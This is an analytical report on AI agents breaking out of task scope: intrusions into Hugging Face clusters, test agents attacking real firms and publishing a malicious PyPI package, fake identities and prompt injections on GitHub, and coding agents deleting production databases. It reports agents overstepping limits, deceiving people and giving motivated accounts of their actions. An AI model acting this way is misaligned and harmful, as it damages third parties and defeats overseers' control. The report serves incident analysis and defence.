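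Hugging Face had given the connector a single credential for all of these clusters and placed it in a built-in group with unrestricted rights. The company acknowledged that it had provisioned the connector wrongly, and that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". At 22:43 the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. The connector also supplied a catalogue of the systems it could reach, which listed about 54 destinations, according to OpenAI.

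Not everyone regards the connector as the decisive link. Delinea says the decisive step was the agents' reading of the 136 keys, and Hugging Face itself wrote that everything afterwards followed from that secret. According to trackr.live, the signing key mattered most.

The connector's shared credential appears to have been the more serious weakness, judging by what each repair would have achieved. The agents could read the cluster's secrets generally, so moving the 136 keys into 136 separate objects would have done little more than force them to make some extra requests, unless reading the objects had required different accounts. A connector credential that worked in only one cluster would have given almost no further access to agents who already had root there, and they would have had to find a new way into each of the other clusters. Companies run separate clusters partly so that a break-in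 at one does not spread, and the shared credential removed that protection.

The shared identity also made the agents harder to trace, as Delinea points out. When agents use the same identity on every cluster, the logs cannot show which system the credential was originally taken from. OpenAI had the same difficulty with the credential its agents shared for the package server.

### The signing key

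The secrets also included a private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. A service that receives such a token checks the signature and then reads details such as whom the token represents, which service it is meant for and when it expires. Someone who steals a token can't change these details, but someone who steals the key can sign new tokens with different details and replace them when they expire.

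Forged tokens are also difficult to detect. The system that issues tokens can log each one, but a thief who signs them elsewhere leaves no such record. The signature is genuine, so nothing about the token looks wrong. According to trackr.live, a service may still refuse a correctly signed token if it runs its own check on what the holder may do. Hugging Face established that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but other services might have refused them.

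Several common precautions do not help here. Restricting each token to one named service stops a thief from reusing it elsewhere, but whoever holds the signing key can sign tokens for any service. Encrypting stored secrets protects against someone who steals the disk, but the agents requested the key from the control plane, which decrypts secrets for anyone with permission to read them. Replacing a stolen key may not take effect at once, because services often keep a copy of the matching public key and accept old signatures until they refresh that copy.

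trackr.live recommends keeping the key in hardware or a separate signing service that never releases it. That is not enough by itself, since a compromised program could still ask the service to sign whatever it wanted. The service would also have to check who each token is for, where it will be valid and how long it will last.

Accounts differ on how much the agents did with this key. According to Delinea, Hugging Face observed the agents using forged tokens to read only their own private datasets. OpenAI says an agent used one to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. Both accounts could be true if the agents already controlled that user's account, but OpenAI does not say that they did. Either way, the agents could have used the key to do far more damage than anyone has reported.

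### The private network and the source code

Hugging Face required requests for its source code to come through its private network as well as carry a valid key, which would normally stop an outsider who had stolen only the key. But the agents found the network's enrolment key among the same cluster's secrets. The enrolment key carried a label meant for automated build jobs, so any device that enrolled with it could reach internal build machines. Delinea counts 181 enrolments, most of them from the sandbox on Modal.

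The agents used both keys to download four private repositories. On 13 July they altered a private repository, opened a draft pull request (a proposed change to the code) and triggered the build system. OpenAI says the resulting job ran a small program that sent a signal over the network. The pull request was closed and its branch deleted before anything was merged or released.

Hugging Face says its execution policies blocked malicious changes to the build scripts. If OpenAI's account is correct, those policies kept the agents from compromising the software that Hugging Face ships but did not stop everything they attempted in the build system.

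The agents had also obtained tokens for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a September study of public traces, found that the agents searched the company's Slack for information about their own evaluation.

### What the agents did not reach

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications, and its published packages and container images matched the expected versions. It found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and CyberGym challenges, but found no access to other customer content. The agents also read the internal database for the dataset service but did not change it, and network records showed no bulk copying.

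Several restrictions blocked the agents without anyone having to respond in time. The main production database accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses, and the agents' two attempts to connect timed out. The cloud provider refused 84 operations against stored credentials and encryption keys. It also refused every attempt to use the node's identity to change cloud resources.

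Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", because it had made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether an action would work without carrying it out. This is some evidence of caution, but the node lacked the rights for those actions, so nobody knows whether the agent would have gone ahead if a dry run had succeeded.

Delinea argues that the carefully scoped controls held and the others failed. That is partly true by definition, since anyone can call a control badly scoped once it has failed. The better evidence is OpenAI's report that the agents had stolen production database credentials, but a restriction on where connections could come from still kept them out of the main database.

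### Where the two accounts differ

The companies disagree most visibly about how many clusters the agents controlled. Hugging Face says the agent became administrator of two clusters almost at once and reached most of the others that trusted the connector. In its summary, OpenAI reports administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and the creation of a privileged pod in another. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI describes administrative and host-level access across multiple clusters, gained less than 13 hours after the first code ran on a single worker.

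OpenAI and Hugging Face may be counting different things. OpenAI describes the agents' use of the connector as read-only inventory, meaning they looked at what was there. Hugging Face counts the clusters where the credential gave the agents full rights, whether or not they used them. OpenAI's count is more useful for assessing the damage, but Hugging Face's is a better measure of what the agents could access.

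Hugging Face's timeline also describes a single agent, but the investigators from METR and Redwood Research found many agents coordinating through the message board. Swarm traces puts the number involved in the attack at about 700. Hugging Face could see the requests it received but not the board. Because the agents shared the board, a credential that one agent found became available to all the others. In one case, an agent running GPT-5.6 took a production credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

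Some of the times conflict too. noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline has commands running as root on the Modal container from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI lists the first code execution there at 08:30. The earlier time is probably more reliable, because Hugging Face worked from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, according to the extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

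The two accounts also differ on how the agents obtained the connector credential. In Hugging Face's version, they first needed root access on a node and the storage driver's tokens. OpenAI says an agent read the connector's secret with a compromised worker's own service-account token. If that wording is exact, at least one worker could read a secret that gave access to other clusters, and the agents didn't need root access or the storage driver's tokens to get it. But OpenAI may only mean a token that the agent had obtained through the worker.

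### The repairs

Hugging Face closed the flaws in dataset processing, so an intruder can no longer use them to get from an uploaded dataset to a production worker. It then blocked all pods from the cloud metadata service, so an intruder on a worker can no longer get the machine's identity from it. It also tightened admission controls, the rules for which pods a cluster will start, to address the step from the storage driver's tokens to root access on a node.

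The company shut down the connector and began rebuilding it. This prevents agents from using it to move from one cluster to the others, provided the new version does not share a credential in the same way. If OpenAI's account of how the agents got the secret is right, this repair matters most, because blocking the metadata service would not have stopped them.

Hugging Face replaced all the tokens and credentials its infrastructure used, including those on clusters the agents had never entered. It also wiped and rebuilt one core cluster as a precaution. According to Delinea, the clean-up was this large because the credentials were long-lived, shared and stored together, so Hugging Face could not prove what the agents had not reached.

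The replacement worked for the credentials already stolen. Swarm traces found Hugging Face keys in material that had stayed on public web pages for more than two months, but the company had revoked the keys in July. OpenAI's agents could still use a stolen signing key on 19 July because nobody had replaced it. But replacing a key doesn't permanently remove a link in the chain, because an intruder who can read the old key from a store of secrets can also read the new one there.

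For that reason, Hugging Face is also moving more of its programs to workload identity, in which the platform gives each program its own short-lived credentials. This reduces the number of long-lived passwords and keys that a worker's environment or a stored secret can expose. Tighter checks on where requests come from should make it harder to use stolen credentials from outside, which is how the agents used the node's identity and the network key.

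The last repair was to the alert system. Hugging Face's monitoring had connected the signs of the attack while it was under way, but rated them too low to call anyone in over the weekend. A severe alert is now supposed to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

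## Test sandboxes connected to the internet: Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and WorkOS

OpenAI's agents had to find flaws in a package server before they could use the internet freely. Agents had open internet access from the start in tests run between January and July 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic thought its agents were offline, while AISI had connected its agents on purpose. Both were running capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. In both sets of tests, some agents attacked real organisations or people.

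### What Anthropic told its models

After OpenAI's first disclosure on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that models in six of those runs had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The review missed a fourth incident, from January, which came to light in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

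One outside partner, Irregular, built the environments for all four. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the hidden data. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the model could reach the open internet, and neither company noticed until the July review. Anthropic says checking every path to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

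The agents could therefore reach the whole internet, even though their nominal permissions excluded it. The false statement in the instructions probably made things worse, because a model that has been told it has no internet access has some reason to treat any website it finds as part of the exercise.

### How simple the access was

The fictional company in one challenge had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked that instead. It took application and infrastructure credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. The September assessment says it also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which the July post did not mention.

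In all four runs the model recognised that the system was real. It assumed the company was in scope for attack because of the shared name and because the exercise network could reach it.

In another case, an internal research model was still working on its target machine when the environment shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, scanned about 9,000 other machines and mistook real companies' machines for those of rival contestants. One company's application displayed credentials on a debugging page and had an SQL injection flaw, a common vulnerability that lets text from a visitor run as a database command. The model used tokens and passwords to get further in and left a remote-control program behind. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name.

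According to Anthropic, the models in the three July incidents used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no login, and did not find any complex vulnerabilities. The victims' systems were already exposed to the internet, so the test boundary was the main thing that should have kept the models away from them.

The incident that worried Anthropic most involved more steps. Claude Mythos 5 read in a challenge document that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account. At one point it looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could register an email address.

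The model eventually opened an account, as any member of the public can, and PyPI accepted its package. Fifteen real systems installed the package before PyPI's security systems removed it about an hour later. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed its own credentials to the code it was checking. The model collected them and used them to enter the company's live database.

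Like the dataset worker at Hugging Face, this scanner processed files from strangers and kept credentials where those files could get at them.

### Anthropic's second reading

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were offline, and it was arguably reasonable for them to take what they found for a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards calling the internet simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

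The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from its run, one at a time and without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way during the run. It could evidently interpret the results, but it read them differently during the task.

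The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the run with altered evidence. One point was just before it committed to publishing the package. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still took the out-of-bounds action in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before.

A blunter statement had more effect. When the latest tool output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica, the model never published the package by its original route. In 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

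Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within three turns. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the most recent message, but in only 40% when it was three turns old. The original run lasted 1,881 actions.

The reminders arrived when the model already had a plan under way and was close to a harmful action, so the experiment doesn't establish that a rule at the start of a long task is nearly useless. Clear limits at the start might have stopped the model from forming the plan, and Anthropic thought they probably would have. Relying on such a rule as the only boundary would still be unwise.

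The replays also make it less reassuring that the newest model stopped on its own, which was the most encouraging part of the July post. When researchers restarted the research model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The model may have been likely to stop eventually, or it may have stopped by chance.

A small change to the task made much more difference. The researchers told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had broken and it gave a valid reason. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The original task had offered no such option. Similarly, in the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An option to stop, which requires no extra access, might have prevented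 both break-ins.

Anthropic is assessing its own models, and it relied heavily on language models to classify the results. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. METR is investigating the four incidents independently. Even so, the September interpretation is more convincing than the July one because it is based on experiments as well as the models' own explanations. Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened without the operational failure that left the environments online.

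### AISI: internet access on purpose

UK AISI's agents did have permission to use the internet. The institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on one of two simulated networks. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do at their best, so it switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking and let the agents go online, where they could download tools. It did not tell them to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for other purposes, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

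Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not independent events.

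That agent had no credentials for the project it attacked. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code, and proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. It then created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

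The agent could only propose code, but the maintainer had the authority to accept it, and the project's users trusted what the maintainer accepted. The agent tried to exploit this transitive trust by making the maintainer a confused deputy. It also planted prompt injections to get other people's AI coding assistants to act for it. These attempts failed. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment.

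One agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had done through their package server.

In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the information to solve the challenge as intended.

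UK AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. This is an important difference from the OpenAI incident, and it means the institute's own systems were never under attack. However, the sandbox had not been set up to protect anyone outside it. AISI had granted internet access only for downloading tools, but the network rules allowed any other use too. This was ordinary over-privilege, and the institute already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It says the risk had been acceptable with earlier models and that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

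### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have left them alone if it had understood that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

When an agent's message history becomes too long for the model to read, the software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and edited it in up to 16 places. The edits stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test, and that the agent was on the real internet. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator produced the responses of GitHub and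 other outside systems. In separate replays, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

After about four of the edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits in place.

Telling Mythos 5 not to attack worked much better than telling it who would be hurt. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits, the model went ahead with the attack in 3 of 25 replays (12%), down from every replay without that section. Järviniemi and colleagues find it concerning that the model still attacked at all, but they point out that such a rule would normally come from the operator, not from a summary of earlier work. A model might reasonably give its own notes less weight.

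This appears to conflict with Anthropic's experiment, in which one plain statement that the host was real ended the original attack, but the two tests differed in ways that could explain it. Anthropic placed its statement in the most recent tool output, before the model had committed to its plan. AISI placed its edits in a summary of a long effort, when the malicious change was ready to submit. Anthropic's scope reminders had less effect as the model continued along a path. If the same is true of other information, AISI's edits should have been weaker. No published experiment has varied the timing and the wording together, so this is only a plausible explanation.

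Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have behaved well partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test. When the researchers instead asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions.

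The models often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. Mythos 5, for example, inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to complete the task.

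That one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer was real, so mistaken arguments would tend to favor the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't, whatever their cause. Mythos 5 also produced more of these mistaken arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, which is stronger evidence because it makes simple incompetence an unlikely explanation. Anthropic also found that the model judged the same evidence correctly when it saw each piece alone, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

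Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the PyPI attack because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Its live blocking monitors did catch the behaviour reliably. A safeguard that relies on the agent's description of its surroundings can fail when the agent's judgement does. A network rule that blocks the connection avoids this problem because it does not depend on that description.

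The replays are limited because the systems in them were simulated. A model that suspected this could have kept attacking without being indifferent to harm. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason, and they believe their main findings about Mythos 5 still hold. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which accompanied the study, says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

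### WorkOS: an internal tool open to the public

In October and November 2026, a researcher's testing agent reached customer records through an internal tool at WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses. The tool was open to the public. The claim that the agent had first escaped from its sandbox rests on the researcher's account.

Whether the agent escaped its sandbox matters for judging the researcher's precautions, but it matters less for WorkOS. Any person or program on the internet could reach the public tool, so containing the agent better would have left the customer records just as exposed to others.

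### Who noticed

The three organisations made different mistakes. Anthropic was wrong about whether its test sandbox had an internet connection. AISI knew about the connection but misjudged what agents would do with it. At WorkOS, outsiders could reach a tool meant for staff. A check of outbound network access would have exposed Anthropic's mistake in minutes. At AISI, the same check would have found everything as configured, and at WorkOS it would not have shown who could reach the tool.

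AISI noticed its incident fairly quickly. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the institute's security team received an alert that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring, but AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. The institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

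Anthropic took much longer, finding the January incident about seven months after it happened. The earliest of the other incidents dated back to April. Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected the intrusion.

Most of those who limited the damage at the time did not know about the tests. PyPI's automated checks removed the malicious package, and the GitHub maintainer rejected a suspicious change. Any stranger would have faced the same checks. UK AISI concedes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

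Both testers have since tightened their controls. AISI no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cyber tests, and staff must now justify each grant of access. It is also adding live monitoring and checking that every task can be solved within the rules. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It has also added a broken challenge, with no solution in scope, to its pre-release model tests.

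## Coding agents that used credentials they inherited or found

Most coding agents work outside test environments, on a programmer's own computer or in a company's cloud account. They can do serious damage there without exploiting a software flaw. Programmers commonly start an agent under their own account, so it inherits their permissions for that session. It can also search their files and may find passwords and tokens created for other work.

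### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had contributed to an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours.

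The newspaper also reported that Kiro could do this because AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval for the changes, although AWS would normally require it.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. A misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) could have led to the same result with any tool or by hand. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. It had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

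Both accounts could be accurate if an engineer held a role that was too broad and Kiro inherited it. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving another Amazon coding tool. The accounts conflict more directly here, because Amazon says the claim that this outage affected AWS is entirely false.

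Amazon is probably right about what made the deletion possible. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, whether or not they use AI. But this criticism applies more to the company than to the engineer, and so does the fix AWS adopted in response, which was to make peer review mandatory for production access.

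Amazon also said it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", according to The Decoder, but that claim is harder to accept. Someone with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but most engineers would hesitate to do that to a live service without asking a colleague. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is true, agents may make different kinds of mistakes, which matters a great deal when they have permission to delete things.

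AWS says that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it takes any action. Either someone changed that setting, someone approved the deletion, or the safeguard failed, and Amazon has not said which.

Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, has published a much more detailed account, including the engineer's supposed instruction to Kiro and the options Kiro considered. These details are not in Amazon's statement or The Decoder's summary. Docker also attributes two outages of Amazon's shop in March 2026 to AI-written code, but Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it had reviewed was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. Docker's argument about permissions is useful, but its account is weak evidence of what happened.

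### Access that suited the user

In the Kiro case the engineer apparently had too much access, but an agent can cause the same damage when its user's access is appropriate. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Because of a small setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real. It was supposed to clean up duplicates, but it erased the live site and a database with years of course data. Grigorev later recovered the data with help from AWS.

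Grigorev had good reason to have permission to delete his own systems, so a review of his permissions would have found nothing to correct. But the agent did not need that permission to update a website. Grigorev wrote that he had relied on the agent too much, and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

### PocketOS and the Railway token

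On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. This time the agent used a credential nobody had given it. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, that the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

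The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway's API, through which programs send it instructions, accepted the token and deleted a production volume. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane.

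Railway confirms the main steps. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The API carried out the deletion immediately, as it would have for any program with a valid token. Railway's account does not mention the staging task, the unrelated file or the purpose of the token, so those details depend on Crane's account.

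When he wrote, Crane believed that the backups were gone too because, according to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were.

The loss was temporary. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, but Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reported that the company had recovered the data by Sunday, and that Crane said the recovery took 30 minutes once the chief executive, Jake Cooper, knew about the problem.

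### What the token was for and what it could do

Crane says PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove custom domains (the web addresses of its services). But when a program presents a token, the server checks the token's scope, not the purpose it was created for, and this token's scope covered everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known.

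According to 6abc, Cooper said the agent had been "granted a fully permission API token". This is misleading because, although the token did have full permissions, PocketOS granted it to a domain-management job and the agent picked it up later. The token was not part of the agent's nominal permissions, but the agent could use it as soon as it could read the file containing it.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have chosen a token with narrower access. Crane says Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is effectively root. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access: a whole account, one workspace, one project (down to a single environment within it), and OAuth, through which a user grants an outside application specific permissions. He says the right scope existed but the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

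Crane and Abdelwahab each seem partly right. Crane overlooked that the first three levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not say that they limit what it can do there. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* describes creating a project token without ever being offered a choice of scope. Customers in the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* also asked for scoped keys.

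A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion. But the domains presumably belonged to live services, so changing them would have required a production token. If that token allowed every operation in production, it could still have deleted the production volume. To limit the token to its purpose, Railway would have needed to offer an ordinary token that could only change domains.

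The agent may have made a similar mistake about scope. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation can be plausible without matching how it reached its decision. Anthropic came to distrust its own models' accounts of the 2026 test incidents for a similar reason.

Crane treats the reply as a confession that the agent broke its safety rules. The rule the agent quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume obviously violates the intent of that rule, but the rule did not mention it. Crane also concludes, more soundly, that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the API and the token system have to enforce limits.

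### The missing configuration file

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported that a coding assistant exposed secrets without deleting anything. When the assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, it read all the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, and leaked live ones. According to the assistant's output, it leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

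The findings probably come from the security company NordLayer, since TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer and its product AI Scout. A month earlier, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had presented AI Scout as a way to see a company's AI tools, prompts and agents in one place. NordLayer therefore has a commercial interest in stories about unmonitored agents. No original study with a method that others could check has turned up, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

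The mechanism is still plausible, because a program can normally read its own environment variables, and an agent that runs commands as its user can usually read that user's configuration files. The model receives whatever the agent reads, so a password can leave the computer even if the agent never uses it to log in. The password may also remain in a saved transcript. The assistant inherited the right to read these settings and found the secrets stored there.

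GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 28.65 million new secrets of this kind in public code on GitHub during 2025. The count excludes private files, which probably hold many more and which an agent on a programmer's computer can also search.

### A separate identity for the agent

One remedy is to give the agent its own identity instead of running it as its user. It would then have its own permissions, and services could distinguish its requests from the user's, which they often can't do now. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports research by the vendor Nudge Security, which found that agents built in customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and escape the usual identity controls.

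Docker argues that this was the main gap in the Kiro case. AWS couldn't distinguish Kiro acting for an engineer from the engineer, so it handled the deletion as the engineer's own request. If Kiro had had its own identity with read-only access to the environment, AWS would have refused the deletion, and the engineer would have seen it as a proposal. A read-only identity would also have protected Grigorev's site. However, this safeguard depends on someone configuring the agent's role correctly, and Amazon says that a misconfigured role was the problem in the Kiro case.

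Giving the agent a separate identity at Railway would not have saved PocketOS's database. The agent would have had its own restricted token, but it could still have found and used the other one, because Railway's API accepts a valid token from any program. Protecting the database would have required blocking the agent from opening the file on the programmer's computer that held the other token.

Docker's product attempts this by running the agent in a small virtual machine that contains only its working folder. The real credentials stay outside, where a proxy (a program that relays the agent's requests) adds them to requests that the user's rules allow. This would have protected PocketOS if the token was outside the working folder. Crane says only that the file containing the token was unrelated to the task, so it could have been in that folder, where the agent would still have found it.

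The proxy can also refuse connections to addresses not on a list of allowed ones. That would have stopped the deletion if the list had excluded Railway, but an agent working on a system hosted by Railway may well need to contact Railway.

An engineer can start an agent under their own account without configuring anything, but giving the agent a separate identity requires someone to decide what it may do and to update its permissions when the job changes. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent stops and the engineer has to step in. Research systems that narrow an agent's permissions for each task are meant to reduce this work. Until they are reliable, people will be strongly tempted to give the agent a copy of the engineer's role, which would bring back most of the original problem.

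### Tokens that expire

Short-lived tokens would have helped PocketOS most. If the token had expired an hour after the domain work, it would have been useless when the agent found it. PocketOS would not have needed to predict that an agent would search its files, or even to remember that the token existed. Expiry also limits how long a thief can use a token stolen from a vendor.

Credential expiry protects against access that people have forgotten, but it doesn't restrict access they are still using, so it would have made little difference to Kiro. The engineer was using their access at the time, which gave the agent a valid session, and a deletion request takes only seconds.

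In the exposed-password case, short-lived credentials would have left less time for anyone to misuse them, but the assistant would still have read any that were valid at the time.

Railway now encourages users to connect agents through its Model Context Protocol server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may access. The agent then receives a short-lived token that doesn't need to be stored on disk. The server offers only predefined tools, which limits what an agent can do through it, but an old token in a file still works through the ordinary API. The PocketOS agent gained access that way. Abdelwahab's claim that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the tools are predefined is therefore too strong.

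Short-lived tokens require people to log in more often. They are harder to use for automated jobs, such as a build that runs at night when nobody is there to log in. These jobs need a way to obtain new tokens, so whatever proves their identity needs protection. At Hugging Face, agents that had taken on a machine's identity requested new tokens.

### Asking first and allowing an undo

A confirmation step would probably have prevented both deletions if it had reached a person who understood the request. Amazon's new peer review adds such a step for production access. It takes a second engineer's time, delays urgent repairs, and works only if the reviewer checks the request carefully. TechTarget reported that in a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software, 96% did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing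 it.

The agent must not be able to answer the confirmation prompt itself. Docker points out that an agent can reply "y" to a command-line prompt within milliseconds. Crane wants a confirmation that no agent can complete, and suggests having the user type the volume's name or confirm by text message or email. But an agent could also type the name, and one with access to the mailbox could answer the email. A message to a separate phone would be safer.

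Many coding tools ask their users before acting. But frequent questions are tiresome, and Nolan reports that some programmers let Claude Code make more decisions alone, partly to save time. According to TechIntelPro, the security company UpGuard examined more than 18,000 agent configuration files that programmers had published on GitHub and found that 20% allowed the agent to delete files without restriction. People who publish these files may not be typical, but the figure suggests that many users give up the protection of being asked first.

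Claude Code asks for approval before it runs shell commands. To make this less tiresome, it lets users answer "Yes, and don't ask again" (TechSpot, *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys*, 2026). It saves these approvals in a settings file, which can end up containing passwords or keys.

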